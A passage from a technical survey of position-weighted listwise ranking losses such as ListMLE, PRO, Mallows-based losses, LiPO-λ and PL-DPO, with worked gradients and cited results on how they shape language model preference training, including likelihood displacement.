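Steeper weights push the worst response (E) down less, but they also weaken the upward push on the second and third best (B and C). B's upward push is 69% of A's under plain ListMLE, 34% with the discount, 19% with the tested p-ListMLE weights and 3% with gain times discount. Using the first stage alone pushes B down as hard as E. C is pushed up only under plain ListMLE.

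At equal scores, training raises the second-best of $n$ items only if

$$\frac{\alpha(2)}{\alpha(1)} > \frac{n-1}{n(n-2)}$$

For five items, the threshold is 27%, and gain times discount is just above it at 29%. For 100 items, the threshold is about 1%, so even weights that halve at each position are well above it and raise the second item's score. Steep weights are therefore more likely to lower the scores of good items in short lists than in long ones.

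Training on the first stage alone never raises B. If the later stages have any weight, the downward push on B is temporary, because the stage 1 gradient shrinks as A pulls ahead and the stage 2 gradient, which raises B, becomes the larger of the two.

In the example with two scorers, both truncated losses in the table are lower for the scorer with the higher NDCG, as is the loss weighted by gain times discount. Truncating after three stages would reverse this, because that scorer makes its worst mistake at stage 3.

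### Weighting whole lists by an outcome

Website logs record the order in which the site showed some items and the outcome, such as how long the reader stayed, but usually not the correct order. *Rank-to-engage* (Jain, Soni and colleagues, 2017) treats the order shown as the target ranking and multiplies the list's whole ListMLE loss by the outcome. A list that readers stayed on for ten minutes therefore counts ten times as much as one they stayed on for a minute.

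Whole-list weights give every stage in a list the same weight, so the gradient is the plain row of the table multiplied by a constant, and E's push is still 1.6 times A's. They therefore change which lists the model imitates most but leave the top-heaviness gap as it is. They can be combined with position weights by multiplication.

The method can favor a worse order if the site shows it more often. Suppose readers stay 300 seconds when A comes before B and 200 seconds when B comes before A. If the site shows both orders equally often, the learned exp(score) of A is 1.5 times that of B, and the model ranks A first. If the site shows B first 90% of the time, the total weights are 180 for B first and 30 for A first, so the model ranks B first. Dividing each weight by how often the site shows that order would correct this.

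Jain and colleagues first tested the method on artificial lists of five items in random order, where they could set how much each position counted. Plain ListMLE learned to sort the items by relevance. When all positions counted equally, the methods tied. When nearly all the value lay in positions 3 and 4, plain ListMLE reached an average outcome of 4.08 and the weighted version 4.75, because putting the best items first no longer gave the best outcome.

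They then used a day of logs from Yahoo, with 4,950 lists of three news articles. For each test list, they took the order each method preferred among those readers had actually seen. Readers spent an average of 367 seconds on the orders preferred by plain ListMLE, which had learned to copy the site's existing ranking, and 405 seconds on those preferred by the weighted version. The site did not randomize these orders, so part of the difference could come from which readers saw which lists.

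A third method did better in both tests, with 5.62 on the artificial lists and 464 seconds on the Yahoo data. It does not use the Plackett-Luce model. It predicts the outcome by multiplying each item's payoff by the value of its position and adding up the results. It estimates both the payoffs and the position values from the data, whereas p-ListMLE assumes how much each position matters. The prediction has the same form as DCG, but with a fitted discount that need not decrease down the list.

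### Ties

The comparisons so far mostly assume a complete target ranking, which search data rarely has. MSLR-WEB10K, a benchmark with 10,000 queries, has up to 908 documents per query but only five rating levels. In MQ2007, 87% of documents have the lowest of three ratings.

Top-heavy weights help with ties at the bottom of the list, as they probably did in the MS MARCO runs, but they make ties at the top more harmful. Suppose A and B both have a rating of 4 and the data happen to list A first. The gap between A and B is an artefact of that order, while the gap between B and C is real. At equal scores, the false gap grows 0.75 times as fast as the real one under plain ListMLE, 1.77 times as fast with discount weights and 1.95 times as fast with the tested p-ListMLE weights. Using the first stage alone is worse still, because it treats B as a failure, just like E. Any cut-off that falls inside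 a tied group has this effect.

Weighting by gain times discount works better. B now has the same gain as A, so the weights become 15, 9.46, 1.5 and 0.43, and the false gap grows 0.93 times as fast as the real one.

#### Random tie-breaking

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the tied items anew at every update, so that the false preferences cancel out on average.

At each update, Jagerman and colleagues' method, ListPL, draws a complete new target ranking from a Plackett-Luce model whose scores come from the ratings. Tied items come out in either order equally often, but items with different ratings can also swap places. If the ratings themselves serve as scores, an item rated 4 precedes one rated 3 only 73% of the time. On MSLR-WEB10K, ListPL had a significantly higher NDCG@10 than ListMLE on test data. ListMLE's results on new queries got worse after about 100 passes through the training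 data, which Jagerman and colleagues attribute to learning the arbitrary order of tied items. Because ListPL also randomizes the order of items with different ratings, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from its treatment of ties.

As a side effect, shuffling pulls tied items towards the same score. Suppose A and B are tied, and exp(score) is 100 for A, 10 for B and 1 for a worse response. A and B both beat the worse response with probability 0.91, which is a loss of only 0.10. But the average loss over the two orders of A and B is 1.31, because the order with B first has a probability of just 0.09. Most of that loss comes from the gap between A and B, and closing the gap would not improve NDCG.

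#### Likelihoods over levels and sets

Other methods remove the order of equally rated items from the loss. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (Zhu and Klabjan, 2020) uses one step per rating level. At each step, it takes each item with the highest remaining rating and computes the probability that the item ranks first in a set containing only that item and all the lower-rated ones. The loss is the sum of the negative logs of these probabilities, each multiplied by the item's gain, $2^r-1$, where $r$ is its rating.

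*Mult-DPO* (2026) deals with recommendations from language models, where the data often consist of a set of items a user liked and a set of others. The exact Plackett-Luce probability that every liked item comes ahead of the rest takes a lot of computation for large sets, so the paper replaces it with one that is easier to compute. The model draws as many items as there are liked ones, with replacement, and the loss uses the probability that every liked item comes up exactly once.

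The different likelihoods give the following values for the top level when the Moon responses have exp(score) of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and A and B are tied for best.

| Event | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 16/31 × 8/15 | 0.275 |
| A and B first, in either order | 16/31 × 8/15 + 8/31 × 16/23 | 0.455 |
| A and B each win a separate contest | 16/23 × 8/15 | 0.371 |
| Two draws with replacement give A and B | 2 × 16/31 × 8/31 | 0.266 |

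The second row is the exact answer. Separate contests underestimate it because A and B compete against the same items, so if one wins, the other is more likely to win too. Drawing with replacement gives an even lower figure because the same item can be drawn twice. *Mult-DPO* proves that its probability never exceeds the exact one, so its loss is an upper bound on the exact loss. The bound is tighter when the rejected items include some that the model scores highly.

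Because of the replacement, however, two draws produce A and B with a probability of at most one half, and reach that maximum only if their scores are equal. The loss therefore never falls below 0.69, however far A and B are ahead of the rest. At the scores in the table, training with this loss slightly lowers A's score (a derivative of +0.03), although A is one of the two best responses. With separate contests, the derivatives for A and B are −0.30 and −0.47, so both scores rise. Separate contests therefore come closer to leaving the order of tied items free.

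Zhu and Klabjan compared their loss, in a neural network they call uRank, with p-ListMLE on four search datasets.

| Dataset | Documents with the lowest rating | p-ListMLE, NDCG@10 | uRank, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 68% | 0.396 | 0.455 |
| MQ2007 | 87% | 0.372 | 0.526 |
| MSLR-WEB10K | 52% | 0.420 | 0.458 |
| MSLR-WEB30K | 52% | 0.410 | 0.471 |

uRank was better on all four and trained 7 to 14 times as fast. The largest difference is on MQ2007, where ties are most common. But uRank also uses gain weights, and the two methods ran on different software. For p-ListMLE, Zhu and Klabjan set the list size to that of the longest list in each dataset, up to 1,251 documents, and such padding can change the position weights. The comparison shows that the whole package works better, without isolating the treatment of ties.

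*Mult-DPO* tests more cleanly whether rating levels are worth keeping. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, it compares a version of the method that uses two sets of films with one that uses four ordered levels. Neither version has preferences among films in the same set or level. With a half-billion-parameter language model, NDCG@5 was 0.065 for two sets and 0.073 for four levels, an improvement of about 12%.

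## Top-heavy losses that do not reweight the likelihood

A position weight changes how much a stage counts in the loss but leaves the choice probabilities at that stage unchanged. Other methods favour the top of the list by changing the probability model, or by replacing the likelihood with a loss that weights pairs of items.

### A temperature for each stage

Dividing every score by a number above 1, called a temperature, makes a softmax choice more even. William Benter's 1994 model of horse races uses this idea to allow chance a larger part in the lower places than in the win. Let $\rho_i$ be the damping factor at stage $i$, which is 1 divided by the temperature. The loss is then

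$$L_B = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(\rho_i s_{(j)}) - \rho_i s_{(i)} \Big]$$

If every factor is 1, this is plain ListMLE. Gormley and Murphy (2008), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data with applications in election studies*, applied Benter's model to an opinion poll on the five candidates in Ireland's 1997 presidential election. They fixed the first factor at 1 and estimated the later ones from the voters' rankings. Each factor multiplies the log-odds between any two candidates, so a low factor means voters chose less carefully at that point on the ballot. *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data* (2014) likewise interprets the factors as the accuracy of each choice.

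Tran and Venkatesh (2014) used the same formula for a different reason in *Permutation Models for Collaborative Ranking*. They wanted a recommender system to treat the start of a user's list as more important than the end, and suggested factors of $1/\log(1+i)$, which is NDCG's discount up to a constant. But a temperature ties the importance of a position to the accuracy of the ranking there, although the two are different.

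When all scores are equal, a damping factor of $\rho_i$ multiplies the gradient of stage $i$ by $\rho_i$, exactly as a position weight of $\rho_i$ would. With the discount as the damping factor, the five Moon responses therefore get the same derivatives as in the discount row of the earlier table.

Position weighting and damping differ once the scores spread out. Suppose that judges who have already placed A, B and C choose D over E two times out of three. With a position weight of 0.43, stage 4's loss is lowest when exp(score) is twice as large for D as for E. With a damping factor of 0.43, it is lowest when exp(score) is five times as large, because $5^{0.43}$ is about 2. Choices lower in the ranking are noisier under the damped model, so the same observed preference implies a larger difference in quality.

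If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, damping therefore distorts the scores, and more data doesn't correct this. Position weights don't distort them. Damping still learns the correct order as long as its factors decrease down the list, by the same argument about exchanging two scores that Lan and colleagues used for p-ListMLE. But if the lower choices really are noisier, damping describes the data better.

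A temperature is also an unreliable way to keep training focused on the top. At equal scores, a factor of 0.43 cuts stage 4's gradient to 43% of its undamped size. But the damped probability approaches 1 more slowly, so the gradient also fades more slowly. Once exp(score) for D is more than about 6.5 times that for E, the damped stage has the larger gradient, and at a ratio of 55 it is 3.6 times as large. Damping can therefore shift training towards the bottom of the list late in training, the reverse of what Tran and Venkatesh intended. Discount factors also do not resolve the example of the two scorers, since the scorer that swaps the top two documents still has the lower loss (3.72 against 4.37).

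### Temperatures that depend on the reward

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PRO, a method that trains language models on ranked responses by combining ListMLE with supervised training on the best response. PRO scores each response by the average log-probability that the language model gives the response's tokens, and it uses no reference model.

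Song and colleagues object that the plain loss treats all the losing responses at a stage alike. In their view, a response that is almost as good as the winner deserves a slight penalty and a much worse one a heavy penalty. They therefore give each response its own temperature, based on the rewards $r$ from a reward model. The loss at stage $k$ becomes

$$-\log \frac{\exp(m_{kk}\, s_{(k)})}{\exp(m_{kk}\, s_{(k)}) + \sum_{j>k} \exp(m_{kj}\, s_{(j)})}, \qquad m_{kj} = r_{(k)} - r_{(j)}$$

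The multiplier $m_{kj}$ is 1 divided by the temperature, and it equals the winner's reward minus the reward of response $j$. The winner's own multiplier, $m_{kk}$, is the largest of these differences. With the Moon ratings as rewards, the multipliers at stage 1 are 4 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C, 3 for D and 4 for E. At stage 4, the multipliers for D and E are both 1.

Some emphasis on the top follows automatically, because the winner's multiplier is its lead over the worst response, and that lead shrinks from one stage to the next. Ties also mostly need no special handling, since a response with the same reward as the winner has a multiplier of 0 and gets no push at that stage.

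Unfortunately, because the multipliers vary, adding a constant to every score changes the probabilities, which it does not do under Plackett-Luce. The next table gives the derivatives from stage 1 when all five scores are equal.

| Rewards | All scores | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | −3.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | −1 | −3.88 | +0.62 | +0.46 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
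| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −1 | −0.33 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.07 |

The first row has the pattern that Song and colleagues wanted, with the heaviest penalty on the worst response. But it assumes an average log-probability of 0, which would mean that the language model was certain of every token. At −1, a more realistic value, the pattern reverses, and B gets five times the penalty of E. The penalty on a losing response is proportional to $m\,e^{-m|s|}$, which grows with the reward gap $m$ only until the gap reaches $1/|s|$. Smaller reward gaps restore the intended pattern, as in the third row. Whether PRO penalises the worst response most therefore depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

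The pushes also no longer cancel. In the second row, the upward push on A is 3.88 and the downward pushes add up to 1.46. Raising good responses more than lowering bad ones may be useful in itself, since a language model can lose fluency when training mainly lowers probabilities. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) derives PRO's gradient and reports that PRO damages a model far less with the temperatures than without them, though it attributes this to more reasonable penalties on the worse responses.

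### The Mallows model with the reverse major index

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, replace Plackett-Luce with a different probability model. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, can train a language model with many models of choice, and the one that did best in their tests is a version of the Mallows model. A Mallows model has one central ranking, and other rankings become less probable the further they are from it:

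$$P(\text{ranking}) = \frac{\phi^{\,d}}{Z}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the central ranking, $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The usual distance, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs of items in the wrong order and gives each pair the same weight.

*On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* (Feng and Tang, 2022) introduced another distance, the reverse major index. It compares only neighbouring items and adds a penalty of $n-i$ when the pair in positions $i$ and $i+1$ of an $n$-item ranking is in the wrong order. With five items, the penalties from top to bottom are 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the paper's example, the central ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and someone ranks the items 4, 2, 1, 3. Four pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's tau is 4. The neighbours 4 and 2 add a penalty of 3, and the neighbours 2 and 1 add a penalty of 2, so the reverse major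 index is 5.

One attraction of this distance is its simple choice probabilities. Whatever set of items people see, the probability that an item is their favourite is multiplied by $\phi$ with each step down the central ranking. If $\phi$ is 0.5 and the central ranking of the Moon responses is A to E, the first-choice probabilities are 16/31, 8/31, 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31. These are exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities for exp(score) values of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. But the two models can give very different probabilities for whole rankings.

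| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Mallows with reverse major index |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| B, C, D, E, A | 0.0003 | 0.052 |

Under Plackett-Luce, a judge is slightly more likely to swap the top two responses than the bottom two. The Mallows model makes the top swap one eighth as likely as the bottom swap. Its emphasis on the top comes from its assumption about how judges err, with no weights added afterwards.

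The last row shows a weakness. Moving A from first place to last carries a penalty of only 1, because B, C, D and E are still in order and the only adjacent pair in the wrong order is E and A, at the bottom. Under the model, a judge is therefore eight times as likely to put the best response last as to swap it with the second-best.

#### From the distance to a trainable loss

In training, the target ranking plays the part of the judge's ranking, and the language model's scores supply the central one. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood is $-\log\phi$ times the sum of the costs of all neighbours in the target ranking that the model scores in the wrong order. This sum changes only when two scores cross, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, the same problem that NDCG has. Tang and Feng replace each yes-or-no count with a sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly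 from 0 to 1:

$$L_M = -\log\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (n-i)\,\sigma\big(s_{(i+1)} - s_{(i)}\big)$$

If the data rank only the top $k$ responses, the loss keeps the first $k-1$ pairs and then compares response $k$ with every response below it, with a penalty of 1 for each. Smoothing makes the loss trainable, but the smoothed loss only approximates the likelihood.

The factor $-\log\phi$ varies between prompts. Tang and Feng estimate it from how concentrated the language model's next-token probabilities are, so prompts with more certain predictions count more. The factor applies to the whole list, so it does not change the balance between top and bottom.

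Each pair in the sum raises the score of the better response and lowers that of its neighbour by the same amount, $(n-i)\,\sigma(1-\sigma)$. At equal scores, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 1/4, so the four pairs push with strengths of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. B gets a downward push of 1 from its pair with A and an upward push of 0.75 from its pair with C, for a net downward push of 0.25. C, D and E have the same net push, so the derivatives are −1 for A and +0.25 for each of the rest, times $-\log\phi$. For every $k$, this matches the pattern of ListMLE truncated after the first stage. The order of B, C, D and E begins to matter only as A's score rises above theirs. If those four scores are still equal, B's starts to rise once exp(score) for A is more than three times B's.

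The sigmoid also changes which mistakes have the most influence on training. Its slope is steepest when two scores are equal and flattens in both directions, so a badly wrong pair has almost no gradient. If A should rank above B but the model scores B higher by 5, the gradient is only 0.027, compared with 1 when the scores are equal. With the logarithmic loss of DPO, it would grow from 0.5 to 0.99. Tang and Feng see the concentration on close comparisons as an advantage, and it does limit the damage from mislabelled pairs, but it also means that training hardly corrects a mistake the model is confident about.

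Smoothing does not remove the weakness of counting only neighbours. The next table starts from the Moon scores and compares two mistakes. One swaps the scores of A and B, and the other puts the worst response, E, first by raising its exp(score) from 1 to 32. The Mallows losses leave out the factor $-\log\phi$.

| Predicted order | Mallows loss | ListMLE loss | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 3.33 | 2.26 | 1.000 |
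| B, A, C, D, E | 4.27 | 2.68 | 0.862 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 3.94 | 8.19 | 0.686 |

NDCG and ListMLE both penalize putting the worst response first far more than swapping the top two. The Mallows loss penalizes it less, even with only the top two positions of the target ranking (2.67 against 3.04). On the two scorers, however, the full Mallows loss narrowly agrees with NDCG (4.48 for the swap at the top and 4.31 for the reversal at the bottom).

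### Pair weights from the predicted ranking

LambdaRank, which Burges and colleagues introduced in 2006, measures directly how much each mistake matters to the metric. It takes every pair of items with different ratings and asks how much DCG would change if the two swapped places in the ranking that the model currently predicts. That change becomes the weight of the pair. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, apply a later version, LambdaLoss, to language models, with log-probability ratios as scores. They call the method LiPO-λ, and its loss is

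$$L_\lambda = \sum_{r_i > r_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\cdot|D(\tau_i)-D(\tau_j)|$$

where $r_i$ is the label of item $i$, $G_i$ is its gain, $\tau_i$ is its position in the predicted ranking and $D$ is the discount. If every weight is 1, this is the DPO loss summed over all pairs.

Each pair is weighted by how much swapping it would change DCG. In the example of the two scorers, the swapped pair at the top gets a weight of (31 − 15) × 0.369 = 5.91, and the pair exchanged between positions 3 and 5 gets (7 − 1) × 0.113 = 0.68. But the sum over pairs does not measure DCG. The total loss is higher for the scorer with the better NDCG (22.3 against 16.6), because correctly ordered pairs with narrow margins also contribute, some with large weights.

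The labels in LiPO-λ make the gains much flatter than in web search. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sample eight responses and compare them all with a reward model. Each response's label is its average probability of winning, which lies between 0 and 1. Rescaled to that range, the five Moon ratings would have gains of 1, 0.68, 0.41, 0.19 and 0. The difference in gain between A and B would then be 1.7 times the difference between D and E, instead of eight times, so most of the emphasis on the top would come from the discount.

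This loss also uses the label values, whereas ListMLE uses only their order. Liu and colleagues compare a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 to one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. ListMLE treats the two lists identically, but the gap in gain between the top two responses is about 58 times as large in the first list as in the second. Pairs with equal labels drop out of the loss, so ties need no arbitrary order.

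### Fixed and moving weights

p-ListMLE weights a mistake by where the items belong, and LiPO-λ by where the model currently puts them. Suppose the model has C and D next to each other in the wrong order. With the gains of the Moon ratings, their pair weight is 0.09 if they are in positions 4 and 5, and 0.74 if the model has wrongly put them in positions 1 and 2. The second mistake does more harm to NDCG. Under p-ListMLE, the stage that should choose C has the same weight in both cases.

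Weights that depend on the predictions cause a problem at the start of training. The log-probability ratios are all zero then, so there is no predicted order, and the weights depend on how the program breaks ties. The next table gives the derivatives for the Moon responses at equal scores, with gains of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0.

| Tie-break order | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | −13.06 | −0.24 | +3.02 | +4.63 | +5.64 |
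| E, D, C, B, A | −7.16 | −2.56 | −0.06 | +2.26 | +7.53 |

If the program breaks ties in the target order, A gets by far the largest push and B gets almost none. If it breaks them in reverse, E gets the largest push and B gets a substantial one. Breaking ties at random averages out these differences over many lists but adds some noise.

The weights also jump whenever two scores cross. With the Moon scores, the weight of the pair A and C is 6 while A is first, and falls to 1.57 as soon as B overtakes A. The total loss then drops from 5.39 to 4.21, even though the swap lowers NDCG. Gradient descent does not seek out this drop, because the weights are constant between crossings and the gradient does not include their jumps. It still raises A's score relative to B's. But the value of the loss is a poor measure of progress, and a small change in the scores can produce a large change in the next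 update.

With fixed weights, the p-ListMLE loss is continuous and convex in the scores, and it is the likelihood of a mixture of truncated rankings. The LiPO-λ loss is not convex and does not correspond to a likelihood, although Liu and colleagues credit the LambdaLoss framework with a theoretical justification and a proof of convergence. The stronger guarantees of p-ListMLE are of limited use for NDCG, however, because its consistency theorem also holds for plain ListMLE.

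It is harder to say how much instability the moving weights cause in practice. Liu and colleagues cite the 2006 LambdaRank paper for the opposite view, that taking positions from the predicted ranking makes the optimisation smoother and works better than using fixed positions. Their own experiments do not test this, but replace the gain differences, the discount differences or both with constants, and find that the full weights work best on their two datasets. A direct test would keep the pairwise loss and the weight formula the same, and compare positions taken from the target ranking with positions taken from the model's predictions.

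## What position weights do to a language model's responses

A search engine uses its scores only to sort existing documents. When the items are a language model's responses, the score usually depends on the probability the model assigns to each one. Training on the ranking therefore changes what the model writes, including text that was not in any of the ranked lists.

### Direct preference optimisation

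The older way to train on human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. The first trains a reward model on human comparisons. The second trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is usually the language model as it was before this step. A number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two steps. They used the fact that the second one has an exact solution:

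$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Plackett-Luce model ignores constants. The language model can therefore supply the scores itself:

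$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

This is the implicit reward. Using it as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss for two responses gives direct preference optimisation (DPO). In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues extend DPO to ranked lists as PL-DPO, which is ListMLE with implicit rewards as scores.

The default $\beta$ is 0.1, so small differences in score correspond to large changes in probability. For exp(score) to be twice as high for A as for B, the ratio of A's probability to B's must grow 1,024-fold from its starting value. Over a response of 200 tokens, that is growth of about 3.5% per token.

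The score measures how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's, so a model can have a perfect ranking by score and still write the second-best response more often than the best. For example, if the reference model made B 5,000 times as probable as A, a 1,024-fold change in A's favour would leave B ahead. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, prove that the best solution to their own ranking loss also puts the probabilities in the right order if $\beta$ is small enough to overcome the reference model's preferences.

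### The first step of training

With position weights, the PL-DPO update moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \beta \sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{(k)}\mid x), \qquad c_k = \alpha(k) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha(i)\,p_i(k)$$

Yamashita and colleagues derive this form for equal weights. Each coefficient $c_k$ is how strongly training raises one response's log-probability, or lowers it if $c_k$ is negative. For any positive weights, the best response has a positive coefficient and the worst has a negative one.

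Training starts with the model equal to its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the equal-score gradients in the earlier tables describe the first step exactly. With five responses, plain PL-DPO pushes the worst one down with a strength of $1.28\beta$ and the best one up with a strength of $0.80\beta$. For any list of five responses, the starting loss is 4.79 with equal weights and 37.83 with weights of 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. A programmer can use these values to check an implementation.

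When $\beta$ is small, these gradients stay roughly accurate well beyond the first step. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised A's log-probability by 2 and lowered E's by 2, the probability of choosing A at stage 1 has risen only from 0.20 to 0.24.

With two responses, a position weight only rescales the loss. Changing $\beta$ also affects how far the two log-probabilities must separate before the gradient pushing them apart fades. Position weights keep this fading, which guards against repetitive, meaningless text. When Rafailov and colleagues raised the preferred response's log-probability and lowered the other's without this fading, their summarisation model produced long runs of the word "when".

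### The second- and third-best responses

Steeper weights help the best response partly by disadvantaging the next ones. The table below shows how far each score has moved by the time A's score has risen by 2.4, assuming that all scores start at zero and each moves freely in proportion to its coefficient.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain PL-DPO) | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
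| 15, 7, 3, 1, 0 | +2.4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| First stage only | +2.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the changes in log-probability are ten times as large. Plain PL-DPO leaves C, which is correct but gives no cause, slightly more probable than at the start. The tested p-ListMLE weights make C about 150 times less probable. B's log-probability still rises, but by less than half as much as under plain PL-DPO.

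As the position weights get steeper, the loss approaches training on the first stage alone. *STAIF* (2026) uses this first-stage loss to train models on complex instructions, with one good response against several bad ones. The loss suits data in which the other responses really are bad. In a ranked list, it makes the second-best response about 400 times less probable, just as it does the worst.

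Much of this difference arises early. Once the model has every choice right by a wide margin, the pushes on A to E approach the ratio 2 : 1 : 0 : −1 : −2 for any positive weights on the first four stages. C's score then stops falling, but it doesn't recover the roughly 0.7 it lost with the p-ListMLE weights.

### Probability that leaves the list

A language model's scores are constrained because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1. The five listed responses usually account for a tiny part of that total, and the loss depends only on the differences between their scores. If A's log-probability falls by 10 and the others fall by 20 or more, the loss can improve even though all five responses have become less likely. The lost probability goes to unranked text outside the list.

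This happens in practice with pairs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred response becomes less probable while the loss improves. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most probability.

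They then trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Some of the probability that the refusals lost went to harmful answers.

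The preferred response's probability fell mainly because the two responses in a pair were similar. Razin and colleagues measured similarity from the model's internal representations of the two texts, and this measure accurately predicted which pairs would cause the fall. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the drop in refusals. Adding an ordinary supervised training term to the loss also prevented it, though refusals rose less than with filtering.

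*LeanPO* (2025) lists other explanations for displacement from earlier work, including limited model capacity and conflicts between training examples. These factors may make displacement worse, but the one-prompt, one-word experiments show that it can occur without them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

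#### Extending the argument to lists

All these experiments used pairs. The same reasoning can be applied to a list by asking how one small update changes A's log-probability. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of response $k$'s log-probability. The change in A's is proportional to

$$\sum_{k} c_k\, m_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{\langle g_A, g_k\rangle}{\langle g_A, g_A\rangle}$$

The overlap $m_k$ measures how much a push on response $k$ also moves A, and A's overlap with itself is 1. In a pair, the coefficients are equal and opposite, so A falls when its overlap with the other response is above 1. This is most likely when the other response is similar to A and longer. In Razin and colleagues' data, the pairs that caused the most displacement often had a longer dispreferred response.

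In a list, the result depends on which response resembles A. The next table uses invented overlaps of 2 for one response and 0.8 for each of the other three. The coefficients are those of the first step, with the p-ListMLE weights rescaled as before.

| Weights | Change in A if B is the most similar | Change in A if E is the most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (plain PL-DPO) | +0.82 | −1.38 |
| 15, 7, 3, 1, 0, rescaled | +0.78 | −0.78 |
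| First stage only | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Steeper weights can make displacement better or worse, depending on the list. If B resembles A, plain PL-DPO pushes B up and A with it, while training on the first stage alone pushes B down, which also pulls A down. If E resembles A instead, perhaps because it is a fluent answer with one serious mistake, plain PL-DPO pulls A down the most because it pushes E down hardest.

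In an experiment from *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a pair also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of the preferred response, while unrelated responses barely changed. This supports the idea that training on one response also shifts the probability of similar ones, so lowering B's probability should also lower that of its paraphrases, some of which may be very good answers.

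Position weights can't stop probability from leaving the list, because the coefficients sum to zero whatever the weights are. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) identify a related weakness in the loss itself in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. DPO is meant to keep the model close to its reference on all possible text, but they prove that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the training data. Under that weaker penalty, if some unlisted response has at least as high a reward, the best solution cuts every listed response to at most 37% of its reference probability. Their proof is for pairs, but it relies on the constant $Z(x)$ cancelling, which also happens at every stage of PL-DPO, so the problem probably extends to lists with any position weights.

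Pipano and colleagues' remedy, SquaredPO, divides $\beta$ by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability, so the effective $\beta$ rises as the response becomes less likely. In their tests on pairs, this reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. One could use the same score in a position-weighted list loss, and the first step would be unchanged because all the ratios start at 1.

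The closest evidence from real lists comes from Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*. They trained models with PL-DPO on chains of video captions, where each caption repeats the previous one with one more error, so the captions in a chain are very similar. They point out that the loss puts no limit on individual probabilities, and they had to add ordinary next-token training to keep the models' text generation from collapsing. This fits displacement, but they didn't isolate the cause or vary the position weights.

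### When the best response deserves more weight

NDCG assumes a reader who scans a list and may stop at any point. A chat user normally sees one response, so the discount at position 2 has no direct meaning. Whether to give the top of the training list extra weight depends on how people will use the trained model.

#### One response per prompt

If the model writes one response, the average quality of its output is what counts. A mistake about a response then matters in proportion to how often the model would write that response, regardless of its position in the list.

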